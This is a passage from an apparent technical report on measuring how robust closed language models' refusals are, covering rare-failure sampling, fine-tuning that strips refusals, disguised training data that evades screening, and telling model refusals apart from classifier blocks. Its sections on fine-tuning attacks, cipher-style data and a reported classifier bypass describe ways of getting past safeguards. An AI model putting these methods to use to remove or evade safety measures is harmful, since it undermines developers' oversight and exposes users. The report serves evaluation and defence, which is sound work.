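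*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar fit and devotes more of its attempts to the requests that have succeeded least often, since these largely determine the result at high N. The data contained 10,000 attempts per request, too few to check forecasts for rates below about one in 10,000.

Other methods need fewer samples but more access. Angell and colleagues shift a model's internal state so that harmful answers become common, sample from the altered model and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires the weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and concentrates on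 partial answers that seem to be heading for the rare outcome. An outsider would need prefill to continue from a partial answer on a closed model.

### What a low rate leaves open

Sampling 300 answers to one request bounds the probability of a harmful answer only for that request as worded. If each answer comes from a different request, the sample bounds the average probability for requests of that kind, and an average of 1% could mean that one request in a hundred gets a harmful answer every time. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 requests in 25 ordinary ways each, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it went from less than one in a million to 19%.

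Answers to identical requests may not be independent, because a service could send the requests to differently configured servers or update the model partway through a test. If 300 answers come in batches of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same batch, they are about as informative as 158 independent answers. With zero failures, the upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 1% to about 1.9%.

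A developer may also restrict an account that sends thousands of harmful requests, which would end the test or change what it measures. OpenAI already runs checks on GPT-6 Astra's agent work, and these checks can stop a conversation for review.

Even an accurately measured low rate of harmful answers does not show that a model's alignment is deep. Suppose one model begins a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and always completes it, while another begins a harmful answer once in 100 tries but recovers 99% of the time. Both give harmful answers at a rate of 0.01%, yet only the second can recover. An evaluator could tell them apart by collecting answers that begin harmfully and counting how many turn into refusals. The model would have written these beginnings itself, unlike a prefill, but collecting 100 of them would take about 10,000 answers from the second model and a million from the first.

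## What does a moderated fine-tuning service reveal?

Prefills, token probabilities and repeated sampling test a model as its developer released it. A fine-tuning API also lets researchers test how much further training it takes to remove the model's refusals. But the developer runs the training and decides which data to accept and which of the resulting models to release. OpenAI is closing its service to outside customers, but its documentation and several experiments show how much these decisions affect the results.

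### The stages of a job

A fine-tuning job starts with a file of example conversations, each pairing a user's message with the answer the customer wants the model to learn. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with 50, according to its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. The customer also chooses which model to train and for how many epochs, or complete passes through the file. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that by June 2025, OpenAI's customers could also choose the random seed and the batch size, which is the number of examples processed before each adjustment of the weights. The largest batch size was 32.

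The provider then screens the file. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how the company checks training data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. If the software finds harmful content above a severity level that customers can't change, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. In a question on Microsoft's support forum, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) quoted a rejection message that gave the category "violence" and the number 70. Ayala's organisation needed the flagged examples to build a classifier and had permission to adjust Microsoft's content filters on finished models, but the training check still rejected the file.

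OpenAI's customers have complained of getting less explanation. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on its developer forum, a customer asked why OpenAI had rejected a file as unsafe. The customer said the content complied with OpenAI's policies, but nobody can check that without the file.

If the file passes, the provider trains the model out of the customer's sight. OpenAI's guide explains only that the company uses the data to update the model's weights. The software might adjust all of them, or it might add a small set of new weights and train only those. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) describes the second technique, called LoRA, as typical of such services. The provider could also mix its own safety examples into the file without the customer noticing. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives more detail about that method. The software samples several answers to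 each prompt, scores them with a grader the customer has set up, and updates the model according to the scores.

After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories of harm, each with its own pass threshold. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which ones it failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and stores only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". Neither company's guide gives the thresholds. Customers whose model passes can send it requests as they would to any other model. OpenAI also provides the checkpoints from the end of each of the last three epochs.

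### How little training GPT-3.5 Turbo withstood

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 22 August 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks* (2023). OpenAI said at launch that it screened training data with its Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text, and with a second system built on GPT-4.

Within two months, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, reported that a few examples were enough to remove most of the model's refusals. Its lead author later led the research on shallow alignment. The team sent GPT-3.5 Turbo 330 harmful instructions, had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and counted the share of answers that received a 5. The only training setting OpenAI let them control was the number of epochs. The table gives the results after five epochs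 on harmful examples:

| Training examples | Answers rated most harmful |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| 10 | 88.8% |
| 50 | 87.0% |
| 100 | 91.8% |

Training on the ten examples cost less than $0.20.

An evaluator would like to turn such results into a rate, such as refusals lost per example, per epoch or per dollar. If a model refuses a share R₀ of harmful requests before training and R(b) after a training budget b, the rate is

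$$\frac{R_0 - R(b)}{b}$$

The GPT-3.5 Turbo results show why this can mislead. The model's harmful share rose by 8.7 percentage points per example with ten examples but only 0.9 with a hundred, because the first ten caused nearly all of the increase. Reporting the smallest number of examples that pushes refusals below a fixed level, such as half, is more informative. For GPT-3.5 Turbo trained for five epochs, that number was ten or fewer. An evaluator can't measure it more exactly through a service that requires at least ten examples.

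Dollars are a worse unit because they depend on the developer's prices and on the length of the examples. OpenAI charged $0.008 per 1,000 training tokens at the time, so $0.20 bought 25,000 tokens. If OpenAI had halved the price, the model would have looked half as robust by this measure, even with the same weights.

Qi and colleagues also trained the model for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of ordinary instructions with answers. The share of answers rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. The starting rates differ because each dataset was tested with a different system prompt. For the open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share rose from below 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly.

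OpenAI's screening flagged none of the hundred harmful examples, so the service trained on all of them and the experiment was a fairly direct test of the model. Stricter screening was already possible, since the researchers' GPT-4 judge gave all hundred examples the highest harm score. The researchers informed OpenAI before publishing. By August 2024, when it opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, OpenAI was also running automated safety evaluations on fine-tuned models and monitoring how customers used them. Nobody is likely to repeat the original experiment, because OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

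### Counting the jobs that never ran

When a fine-tuning service rejects a dataset, an evaluator can't observe how training on it would have changed the model. Suppose an evaluator prepares ten datasets to find out how often fine-tuning removes a model's refusals. The service rejects six and trains a model on each of the other four. One of those four models stops refusing.

The service-level rate is one in ten. It measures system-level robustness, because it describes how often a customer who submits datasets like these gets a model that no longer refuses. Among the jobs that the service trained, the rate is one in four. The model's own rate is the share of the ten datasets that would have removed its refusals if the service had trained on all of them. It could be as low as one in ten, if none of the six rejected datasets would have removed them, or as high as seven in ten, if all six would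 have.

For n datasets, of which the service rejects r and k are known to have removed the refusals, the model's own rate p lies in the range

$$\frac{k}{n} \le p \le \frac{k+r}{n}$$

The width of this range is r/n, the share of datasets that the service rejects. Submitting a hundred datasets instead of ten would not narrow the range if the service still rejected 60%.

The model's own rate is probably above 25%, because the rejected datasets were probably more damaging than the accepted ones. The screening is meant to catch harmful content, and harmful examples did far more damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo than ordinary ones. However, the screening also rejects some harmless files.

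Even the range describes only these ten datasets. If the evaluator wants to generalise from the four trained jobs to all datasets the service would accept, one loss in four gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.6% to 81%.

The safety evaluation after training can hide the most important result. If the provider had blocked the one model that stopped refusing, the evaluator could have tested only the other three, and the rate among released models would have been zero. An evaluator should therefore report blocked models separately, as models that may have stopped refusing. A model that fails the safety evaluation for sexual content may still refuse to help with weapons.

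A cost measured in dollars can omit the rejections entirely. Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail its safety checks, so the six rejected datasets would add nothing to an evaluator's cost there.

A provider can also change its checks between two tests. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer repeated a GPT-4.1 mini job with the same data, seed and settings. The model passed OpenAI's safety evaluation the first time but failed it the second. According to a reply in the thread, OpenAI then released an update to prevent this from happening again. Identical jobs run months apart on the same snapshot may therefore give different results, so evaluators need to record the dates of their jobs as well as the settings.

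### Ordinary data on GPT-4o mini

For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, researchers at Canada's National Research Council trained open-weight and closed models on the same ordinary data. They used Qi and colleagues' versions of Alpaca and Dolly, which contain no safety-related questions, and cut Alpaca to 14,624 examples to match Dolly. They then measured the share of harmful requests each model fulfilled on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 requests in 44 categories.

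The two open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, became substantially more harmful after training on either dataset. The researchers repeated each training run with five seeds, and the seed alone could change the result considerably. After four epochs on Dolly, the most harmful Llama model fulfilled 82% of the requests and the least harmful 73%.

By contrast, GPT-4o mini fulfilled fewer harmful requests after training on either dataset. When the researchers trained it on Alpaca with five different seeds, the resulting models were safer than the original on average, but their safety varied widely.

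GPT-4o mini was trained for five epochs with a batch size of 32, which cost $17.42 for Alpaca and $37.95 for Dolly, whose examples are longer. The researchers could query the original model and the versions saved after the third, fourth and fifth epochs. With 14,624 examples, an epoch takes 457 steps, so the earliest fine-tuned version they could test had already trained for 1,371 steps. Llama-2-7B-Chat lost most of its refusals within six steps when researchers trained it on harmful examples. Tests of the saved GPT-4o mini versions would have missed a similar early drop if the model had recovered by the end of the third epoch. An evaluator who wants to see the early steps has to pay for separate, shorter jobs.

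OpenAI's job log shows that after about 42 minutes of training, the service spent 13 minutes evaluating the new model against OpenAI's usage policies before making it available. The researchers suspected that OpenAI also applied other safeguards, either during training or when the model answered. They concluded that they "cannot say much about the direct impact of fine-tuning on safety".

The check in the log cannot by itself explain why GPT-4o mini became safer. An evaluation that passes or blocks a finished model affects which models customers receive, but doesn't make any of them refuse more often. OpenAI might have added safety examples to the training data, used a training method that changes the model less, or filtered the answers. The ordinary training data might also have made this model more cautious.

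Qi and colleagues had tested adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. After fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset alone, 31.8% of the model's answers were rated most harmful, compared with 5.5% for the original model. Mixing in 250 to 1,000 safety examples reduced the share to between 19.7% and 22.1%. A similar mixture would therefore probably not have made GPT-4o mini safer than it was before fine-tuning, although OpenAI could have used more or better safety data.

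Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly made GPT-3.5 Turbo more harmful and GPT-4o mini less harmful, but this difference does not show that GPT-4o mini's alignment is deeper. The experiments differed in the number of epochs, the test questions and the judge, and OpenAI had added safeguards between them.

Testing a fine-tuned model can lead the provider to flag the account. Partway through the experiment, OpenAI warned the researchers that it had flagged theirs for generating political campaign material. They attributed the warning to one of SORRY-Bench's categories and left out that category's ten questions for the rest of the work. Although refusal failures were lower, when the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o mini did answer requests for hate speech, some of their answers were more toxic than anything the researchers had seen from the original model.

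### What screening misses

Researchers have repeatedly produced models that answer harmful requests from training data that passed a provider's screening. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), by a team that included researchers at Anthropic, tested what a provider could do about this. The team fine-tuned copies of an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B. Some copies learned harmless tasks, such as answering questions about proteins, while others learned to respond to harmful requests in disguised form. The team then compared four ways of detecting the disguised requests. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across seven kinds of disguise:

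| Detection method | Disguised harmful requests detected |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0–0.2% |
| A Claude model that nobody had fine-tuned | 45.8–100% |
| The fine-tuned model judging the request itself | 87.4–99.9% |
| A probe reading the fine-tuned model's internal state | 96.8–100% |

The Moderation API reads only the text, and a disguised request looks harmless. The probe is a simple classifier whose input is the model's internal state after the model has read the request. A model that has learned to understand a disguise has to represent the hidden meaning somewhere to respond to it, so the probe has something to detect.

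The team trained the probe on several fine-tuned copies of the model at once, including copies that had learned four of the seven disguises. It detected 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% of requests in the three disguises it had not been trained on. It also had to recognise ordinary requests as harmless. On test sets for models fine-tuned on harmless data, its accuracy was at least 99.6%, while the Moderation API's was below 80% on all but one set.

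The instructions for the two methods that asked a language model to judge the request included a warning about disguised text, along with examples. Even so, the Claude model missed more than half of the requests in its worst case. If the fine-tuned model is the judge, an attacker who controls the training data could also teach it to give false verdicts.

These results come from a single open-weight model, and the team didn't test the probe against attackers who knew about it and tried to evade it. The results also don't show whether OpenAI or any other provider uses such a probe. Running one requires access to a model's internals, so an outside evaluator can't use it to check a closed model.

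If providers adopted probes, which run while customers use the model, they could accept more datasets and release more models, then block individual harmful requests. Evaluators would have fewer missing results, but fine-tuning experiments would become harder to interpret in a new way, because an evaluator might mistake a blocked request for a refusal by a model that no longer refuses.

### Testing with harmless data

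Ordinary datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly give outsiders the clearest fine-tuning test. A service should accept nearly all of this data, and if it rejects none, the lower and upper limits for the model's own rate are equal. The evaluator doesn't have to collect harmful training examples or break the provider's rules on training data. The results also matter to ordinary customers, who need to know whether adapting a model to their business will make it less safe.

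An evaluator can also train an open-weight model on the same files and compare the closed model with this one, whose training is fully visible. This works only if researchers agree on the files. For *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla examined 24 recent methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning. The methods' own developers had evaluated more than 60% of them on a combination of datasets used for no other method.

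The Canadian researchers ran a control that could help separate the effect of the data from that of the service. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then trained it on its own answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than the versions trained on the original answers, which suggests that most of the harm comes from new content and little from the training procedure. An evaluator could run the same control through a fine-tuning API. If a closed model's refusals increased markedly after training on its own answers, hidden safety data or a filter would be a likely explanation.

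Several seeds are also necessary because there was a nine-point spread among the Llama models. Five runs on GPT-4o mini would cost about $87 at the price the researchers paid for Alpaca.

Harmless data cannot show how well a model would withstand deliberate attempts to remove its refusals. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised its share of harmful responses to 31.8%, but ten harmful examples raised it to 88.8%. A model that keeps its refusals after ordinary training might still lose them just as quickly to harmful training, and an outsider cannot test this if screening blocks every harmful dataset they submit.

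Even when the fine-tuning data is harmless, a good result is harder to interpret than a bad one. If the released model refuses much less often than the original, its refusals have weakened despite any safeguards the provider applied. But if it refuses as often as before, the model may be robust, or the provider may have protected it during training or filtered its answers afterwards.

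## Is it the model that refuses, or a filter around it?

When a closed model doesn't help with a harmful request, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked the request before it reached the model or cut off the model's answer. An evaluator measuring alignment depth has to know which happened, but public APIs give only partial evidence.

### From the request to the answer

The developer first decides whose requests to accept. For example, Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified. Since October 2026, companies that resell Claude have also been able to tell Anthropic which customer each request is for, so that Anthropic can ban one customer instead of the whole company.

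An input classifier may read the request and block it if it looks dangerous. If the request passes, the model receives it together with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever runs the product. Changing these instructions can change what the model refuses, even though its weights stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the social network X ran the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

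An output classifier may check the model's answer as it is generated and cut it off. Developers also look for misuse afterwards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists classifiers, training the model to decline, and later analysis of usage patterns as separate safeguards. A product can also pass a blocked request to a fallback model, usually a less capable one, which may answer it.

Leaving fallback aside, a harmful answer reaches the user only if every layer lets it through:

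$$P(\text{harm}) = P(A)\,P(I \mid A)\,P(M \mid A, I)\,P(O \mid A, I, M)$$

Here A means the developer accepts the account, I means the input classifier passes the request, M means the model gives a harmful answer under its system prompt, and O means the output classifier lets the answer through. Each probability after the first applies only to requests that got past the earlier layers.

This condition matters because layers often catch the same requests. Suppose that 90 of 100 harmful requests are blatant and ten are subtle, and that the input classifier and the model would each stop all the blatant ones but none of the subtle ones. All ten subtle requests then get a harmful answer, so the combined rate is 10%. Multiplying the two layers' separate rates of 10% would give 1%.

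A fallback model adds a term. If the requested model gives harmful answers to a share h₁ of all requests, the product sends a share b to the fallback model, and the fallback model gives harmful answers to a share h₂ of those, then

$$P(\text{harm}) = h_1 + b\,h_2$$

With h₁ at 0.5%, b at 40% and h₂ at 2%, the total is 1.3%, and the fallback model accounts for more than half of it. Monitoring after the answer doesn't change these rates for a first request, but it can change them for later requests if it gets the account restricted.

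### Two products with the same failure rate

Products A and B are invented examples. Product A has no filter, and its model complies with 1% of harmful requests. Product B's model complies with 50%, but an output filter lets through only 2% of the harmful answers.

| Condition | Harmful output, product A | Harmful output, product B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1% | 1% |
| Filter passes 10% of harmful answers | 1% | 5% |
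| Filter fails completely | 1% | 50% |

If both products show the same message whenever they don't help, an outsider who sends 1,000 harmful requests to each will get about ten harmful answers from each. Sending a million requests would give a more exact estimate of that 1% rate, but it would not show how much of the protection comes from the model, because any compliance rate m and filter passing rate f with m × f = 0.01 would give the same result. The difference matters because, if the filter fails, product B will give harmful answers fifty times as often as product A.

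An evaluator can tell the products apart if the API reports filter blocks separately. Product B's thousand requests would then show up as about 500 refusals by the model, 490 blocked answers and ten harmful answers that got through. The evaluator could estimate that the model complies half the time, provided that the filter blocks only harmful answers.

Blocks at the input reveal less about the model, because it never responds to the blocked requests. Suppose an input classifier blocks 600 of 1,000 requests, and the model refuses 380 and answers 20 harmfully. Without the classifier, the model could have complied with between 20 and 620 requests, so its own rate of harmful compliance is between 2% and 62%. Rejected datasets leave a range in a fine-tuning experiment for the same reason.

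### What the API reports about a refusal

Anthropic labels many of these blocks. According to its *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier declines a request to Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 or certain other recent models, the API returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" in the field that records why the output ended. A second field can name one of five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says the API has used this stop reason for classifier interventions since the Claude 4 models.

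A named category is good evidence that a classifier fired, but it doesn't show whether the model would have refused on its own. It also doesn't show that the request was harmful, because Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger the categories.

The source of a refusal is less clear when the category field is empty. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) states that refusals by the model itself carry the same stop reason as classifier blocks. Anthropic's newer guide describes that stop reason only in connection with classifiers and says that the category is empty when a refusal fits none of the five categories. An evaluator should therefore count refusals without a category separately. If a refusal comes as ordinary text with an ordinary stop reason, the model most likely wrote it.

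Evaluation software may rename these labels. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records the stop reason as "content_filter" and keeps Anthropic's category. If the model itself produced one of these refusals, the new name would hide that.

A Claude refusal can arrive before any output or partway through an answer. In the second case, the model had started to answer and something stopped it, which is the best public evidence that the model was complying. Someone still has to read the partial text, because it may be harmless or the model may have been about to refuse. Anthropic advises customers to discard partial output, which is sensible for an app but destroys this evidence. With fallback turned on, customers who don't stream the answer never get the partial text, so the result looks like a refusal before any output. The record of token use still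 includes the tokens that the stopped model generated.

In June 2026, Bricken and colleagues wrote that Anthropic did not charge for classifier blocks that came before any output. On 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging for such refusals in three categories: biological harm, competing AI models and reasoning extraction. A charge can therefore follow either a classifier block or an ordinary refusal by the model, so the bill adds little information beyond the category field. Comparisons of bills from before and after that date would also reflect the change in Anthropic's pricing policy.

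**Delay.** When a classifier declines a streamed request before any output and a fallback model takes over, the customer waits for both attempts before the first data arrives. A long wait might therefore indicate a hidden block, but it might equally come from a busy server or long hidden reasoning. Delay is weak evidence unless the API's own records confirm a block.

### When the wording misleads

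The tone of a refusal, terse or considerate, is an unreliable sign of whether it came from a filter or the model, because a short refusal may just be the model's usual style. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, 92% of GPT-4o's refusals gave no reason, as did 77% of those by the open-weight Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92% of its refusals.

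Even an explicit reason for a refusal can be wrong. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked models to repeat passages of text and counted any failure to do so as a refusal. In the first round of tests, GPT-4.1 refused 166 times and gave the length of the text as the reason in 103 of those cases, although the requests exceeded no limit in OpenAI's documentation.

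Some blocks appear as technical errors. In the same study, OpenAI's API sometimes returned an error saying it had limited access to the content for safety reasons, with an error code that was not in its API documentation. DeepSeek's API returned the message "Content Exists Risk" and classed a correctly formatted request as invalid. These messages are clearer evidence of a filter than most polite refusals, but test software that discards failed requests would delete them.

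### Studies that count blocks separately

Researchers handle such blocks differently. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 2% of cases were API errors showing that a safety filter had blocked the request. The study treats these as the barest possible refusals. In an example from *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), Microsoft's Azure service blocked a request to OpenAI's o4-mini before the model generated anything. The study counts this as a refusal by o4-mini but flags it so that readers can exclude such cases.

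*UniSAFE*, which tests models that handle both text and images, looked for refusal phrases in the first 20 characters of the output to tell refusals by the model from refusals by the system. It found no sign of a working safety filter in any of the open models, but the closed commercial models showed safety mechanisms, which varied from one model to another. Comparing overall refusal rates would therefore mean comparing unfiltered models with filtered products.

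A filter can stop nearly all of a test from reaching the model. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles hidden in stories, made 600 attempts with each model. A content filter blocked 585 of the attempts with Claude Fable 5.1, and one more failed in transmission. On the 14 that got through, including several of the hardest puzzles, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Filters also blocked 206 attempts with Fable 5, 176 with Opus 5 and 155 with Sonnet 5, but none with the older Haiku 4.5. Presentation also mattered. With Opus 5, all 120 puzzles in a formal style failed, but some written as prose succeeded. A safety test with the same pattern of blocks would provide almost no evidence of how Fable 5.1 itself responds.

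Researchers who add their own filter to an open-weight model can tell whether the model or the filter refused. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a classifier called Jev estimated the probability that each of 970 prompts was harmful before a small Qwen model answered. In one set-up, prompts below 0.3 went straight to the model, and Jev blocked those at 0.9 or above. For prompts in between, the model wrote an answer, and Jev released it only if the answer's estimated harmfulness was below 0.5. The study sorted outcomes into four groups: answered, refused by the model, blocked at the input or blocked at the output. An outside evaluator of a closed product needs the same four groups, plus a fifth for unclear outcomes.

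### How often the classifiers fail

If developers published what share of harmful requests or answers their classifiers miss, outsiders could estimate the model's own compliance rate. For example, product B's evaluator could divide the 1% rate of harmful outputs by the 2% rate at which the filter lets harmful content through, which gives the model's compliance rate of 50%. The figures in Anthropic's two posts about Fable 5's safeguards don't allow this calculation.

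The most specific one followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier and reports that it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This figure covers only one technique, which the developer had already studied, and the miss rate could be much higher for an unfamiliar one.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A high refusal rate on borderline questions may therefore come from the filter's settings and have little to do with the model's training.

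Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and that a retrained classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in August 2026. This reduction is relative, so it could be a drop from 20% to 3% of requests or from 2% to 0.3%. It also counts all fallbacks, not just mistaken ones, so it doesn't measure what share of harmless questions the classifier still blocks or what share of dangerous ones it misses.

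### Which model answered?

Even when a refusal clearly came from a model, it may not be the model the evaluator thinks it is, because some model names are aliases that point to whichever model the developer chooses. OpenAI changed the model behind its alias "chat-latest" in June, August, October and November 2026, so two tests of it a few months apart may have measured different models. OpenAI recommends other names for products in regular use. Another alias, "gpt-5.6", points to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three models in that family.

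A more specific name reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how both processed images and advised customers to rerun evaluations that used them, but it didn't change the models' names. The date of a test is therefore as important as the model's name.

Fallback can mix two models in a single test. When Fable 5 launched, customers could choose to send blocked requests automatically to Opus 4.8, and by August biology requests were going to Opus 5. If a classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, the fallback model continues from the text already written, so one answer may contain text from both models. Anthropic marks the point where the model changes and lists every attempt in the usage record.

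After one request in a conversation has fallen back, the API can send later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. No classifier blocks these later requests, so the answers contain no marker, although the usage record still shows which model produced them. An evaluator who assumes that every answer came from the requested model could attribute Opus 4.8's refusals to Fable 5. Turning fallback off during testing is the simplest way to avoid this mistake.

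### Detecting a substituted model

A company that runs someone else's model could secretly replace it with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* compared several ways to detect this. A common way to cut costs is quantization, which stores the weights less precisely and changes the model's behaviour only slightly.

- **Recognising the style.** In earlier research, a classifier trained on sample answers could tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. When the paper used classifiers to separate original models from their quantized versions, accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing.
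- **Asking the model.** Models often named their family or developer but rarely gave a reliable size or precision. A system prompt that assigned them another identity made their answers much less accurate.
- **Running a benchmark.** Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its quantized version scored 77.8%.
- **Comparing many answers.** A statistical test can measure whether two sources produce the same range of answers. It often missed substitution in smaller models even when every answer came from the quantized version. With larger models, once the provider mixed in 20% quantized answers, the test detected them no more often than it raised false alarms.

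The last method uses the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here x and x′ are answers from source P, y and y′ are from source Q, and k is the number of positions where two answers have the same token. The result is above zero if answers resemble others from their own source more than answers from the other source.

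Log-probabilities gave a stronger signal, but the tester has to compare them with those from their own copy of the claimed model, which according to the paper rules out proprietary models. Developers could instead run models in trusted execution environments, secure areas of a processor that can prove which software is running. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced the number of tokens per second by less than 3%. Outsiders can't set this up themselves, because the provider has to install the hardware and publish something to check the proof against.

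*API-TAIL* (2026) needs nothing from the API except the text of its answers. It measures how surprising each answer is under the claimed model and adjusts the temperature until the scores centre on zero. This absorbs most of the differences between honest providers, such as different sampling settings or system prompts. The method then counts the answers that remain more than three standard deviations too surprising. With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary endpoints. In its worst setting, though, it never detected 10% substitution by an older Qwen model. Calculating the surprise requires the claimed model's weights, so this method cannot verify a closed model either.

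For a closed model, outsiders can more realistically check whether an endpoint still behaves as it did last week. Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability method does this without the weights. Checking one endpoint hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Of the 37 changes they suspected, 34 were in open-weight models. The other three included suspected changes to xAI's Grok 4 and to GPT-4o on Azure. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. If an API doesn't return log-probabilities, an evaluator can still compare new answers with saved ones, but that comparison is much less sensitive.

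### The product or the model?

There is a good case for measuring the whole product, because its users, including those who try to misuse it, face every layer at once. A model that complies with half of all harmful requests does little harm through an API if a reliable filter catches the answers. Testing the model alone would also ignore the safeguards that developers rely on when deciding to release it. Anthropic argues that the layers together make Fable 5 very difficult to misuse, and an evaluator can check that claim only by testing them together.

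One reason to measure the model itself is that the same model can appear in several products. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and released it only to a small group of trusted partners. A harmful-output rate measured on Fable 5 therefore doesn't apply to Mythos 5. Another reason is that anyone who stole the weights would get the model without any filter.

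Filters can also fail while a product is in use. After the US government learned of the Amazon researchers' technique, it imposed export controls on both models on 12 June 2026, three days after their release. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic says the technique exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. But when someone bypasses a classifier, the remaining protection depends largely on the model's own training, which the product's overall refusal rate does not measure.

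The model's own rate matters more for questions about alignment depth. The product's rate better shows what users can obtain on the day of the test, but it may go out of date as soon as the developer retrains a classifier. Measuring the model's rate directly usually requires privileged access, because the developer has to switch the filters off. Without that access, an evaluator can report the product's rate, the number of requests stopped at each identifiable layer, and the range of model rates consistent with those figures.

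## What does privileged access add?

Developers sometimes give selected evaluators more access than the public API offers. They may switch off filters, restore a control they have withdrawn from customers, or let evaluators run experiments on the weights. Researchers disagree about how much privileged access an evaluation needs.

### The case for looking inside the model

Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators get too little evidence from sending requests to a model and reading its answers. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. They can prove that a weakness exists by finding one harmful answer, but they can't rule out weaknesses with any number of safe ones. A developer who knows the test questions can also change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying flaw.

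Evaluators who have the weights can look for failures more efficiently. Gradients indicate which changes to an input would bring the model closer to a harmful answer, while evaluators limited to queries must find those changes by trial and error. Having the weights also lets evaluators alter the model's internal state directly. Casper and colleagues argue that some failures are easier to find this way, and that staying safe under such changes gives stronger assurance about a model's worst behaviour. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which can bring back abilities that safety training has only suppressed.

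The paper acknowledges some limits to this argument. Tools for interpreting a model's internal state are imperfect, and applying the most thorough ones to large models is an unsolved problem. Some query-only attacks on language models are competitive with gradient-based ones. Outsiders can also partly make up for missing weights by developing a test on an open-weight model and trying it on a closed one.

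Information about how the developer trained the model would help too. Fine-tuning depends on settings that the developer may have spent weeks or months choosing, and an evaluator who picks poor ones can make a model look more robust than it is. It would also help to know whether the developer trained the model on responses with harmful beginnings followed by refusals, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama 2. If so, a flat refusal curve might partly reflect training on the test's format.

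### Is black-box auditing enough?

Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms using only their inputs and outputs, rejected all five of the paper's criticisms of black-box audits in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She mostly has in mind systems that make decisions about people. If such a system treats black patients badly, for example, the harm shows up in its ordinary decisions.

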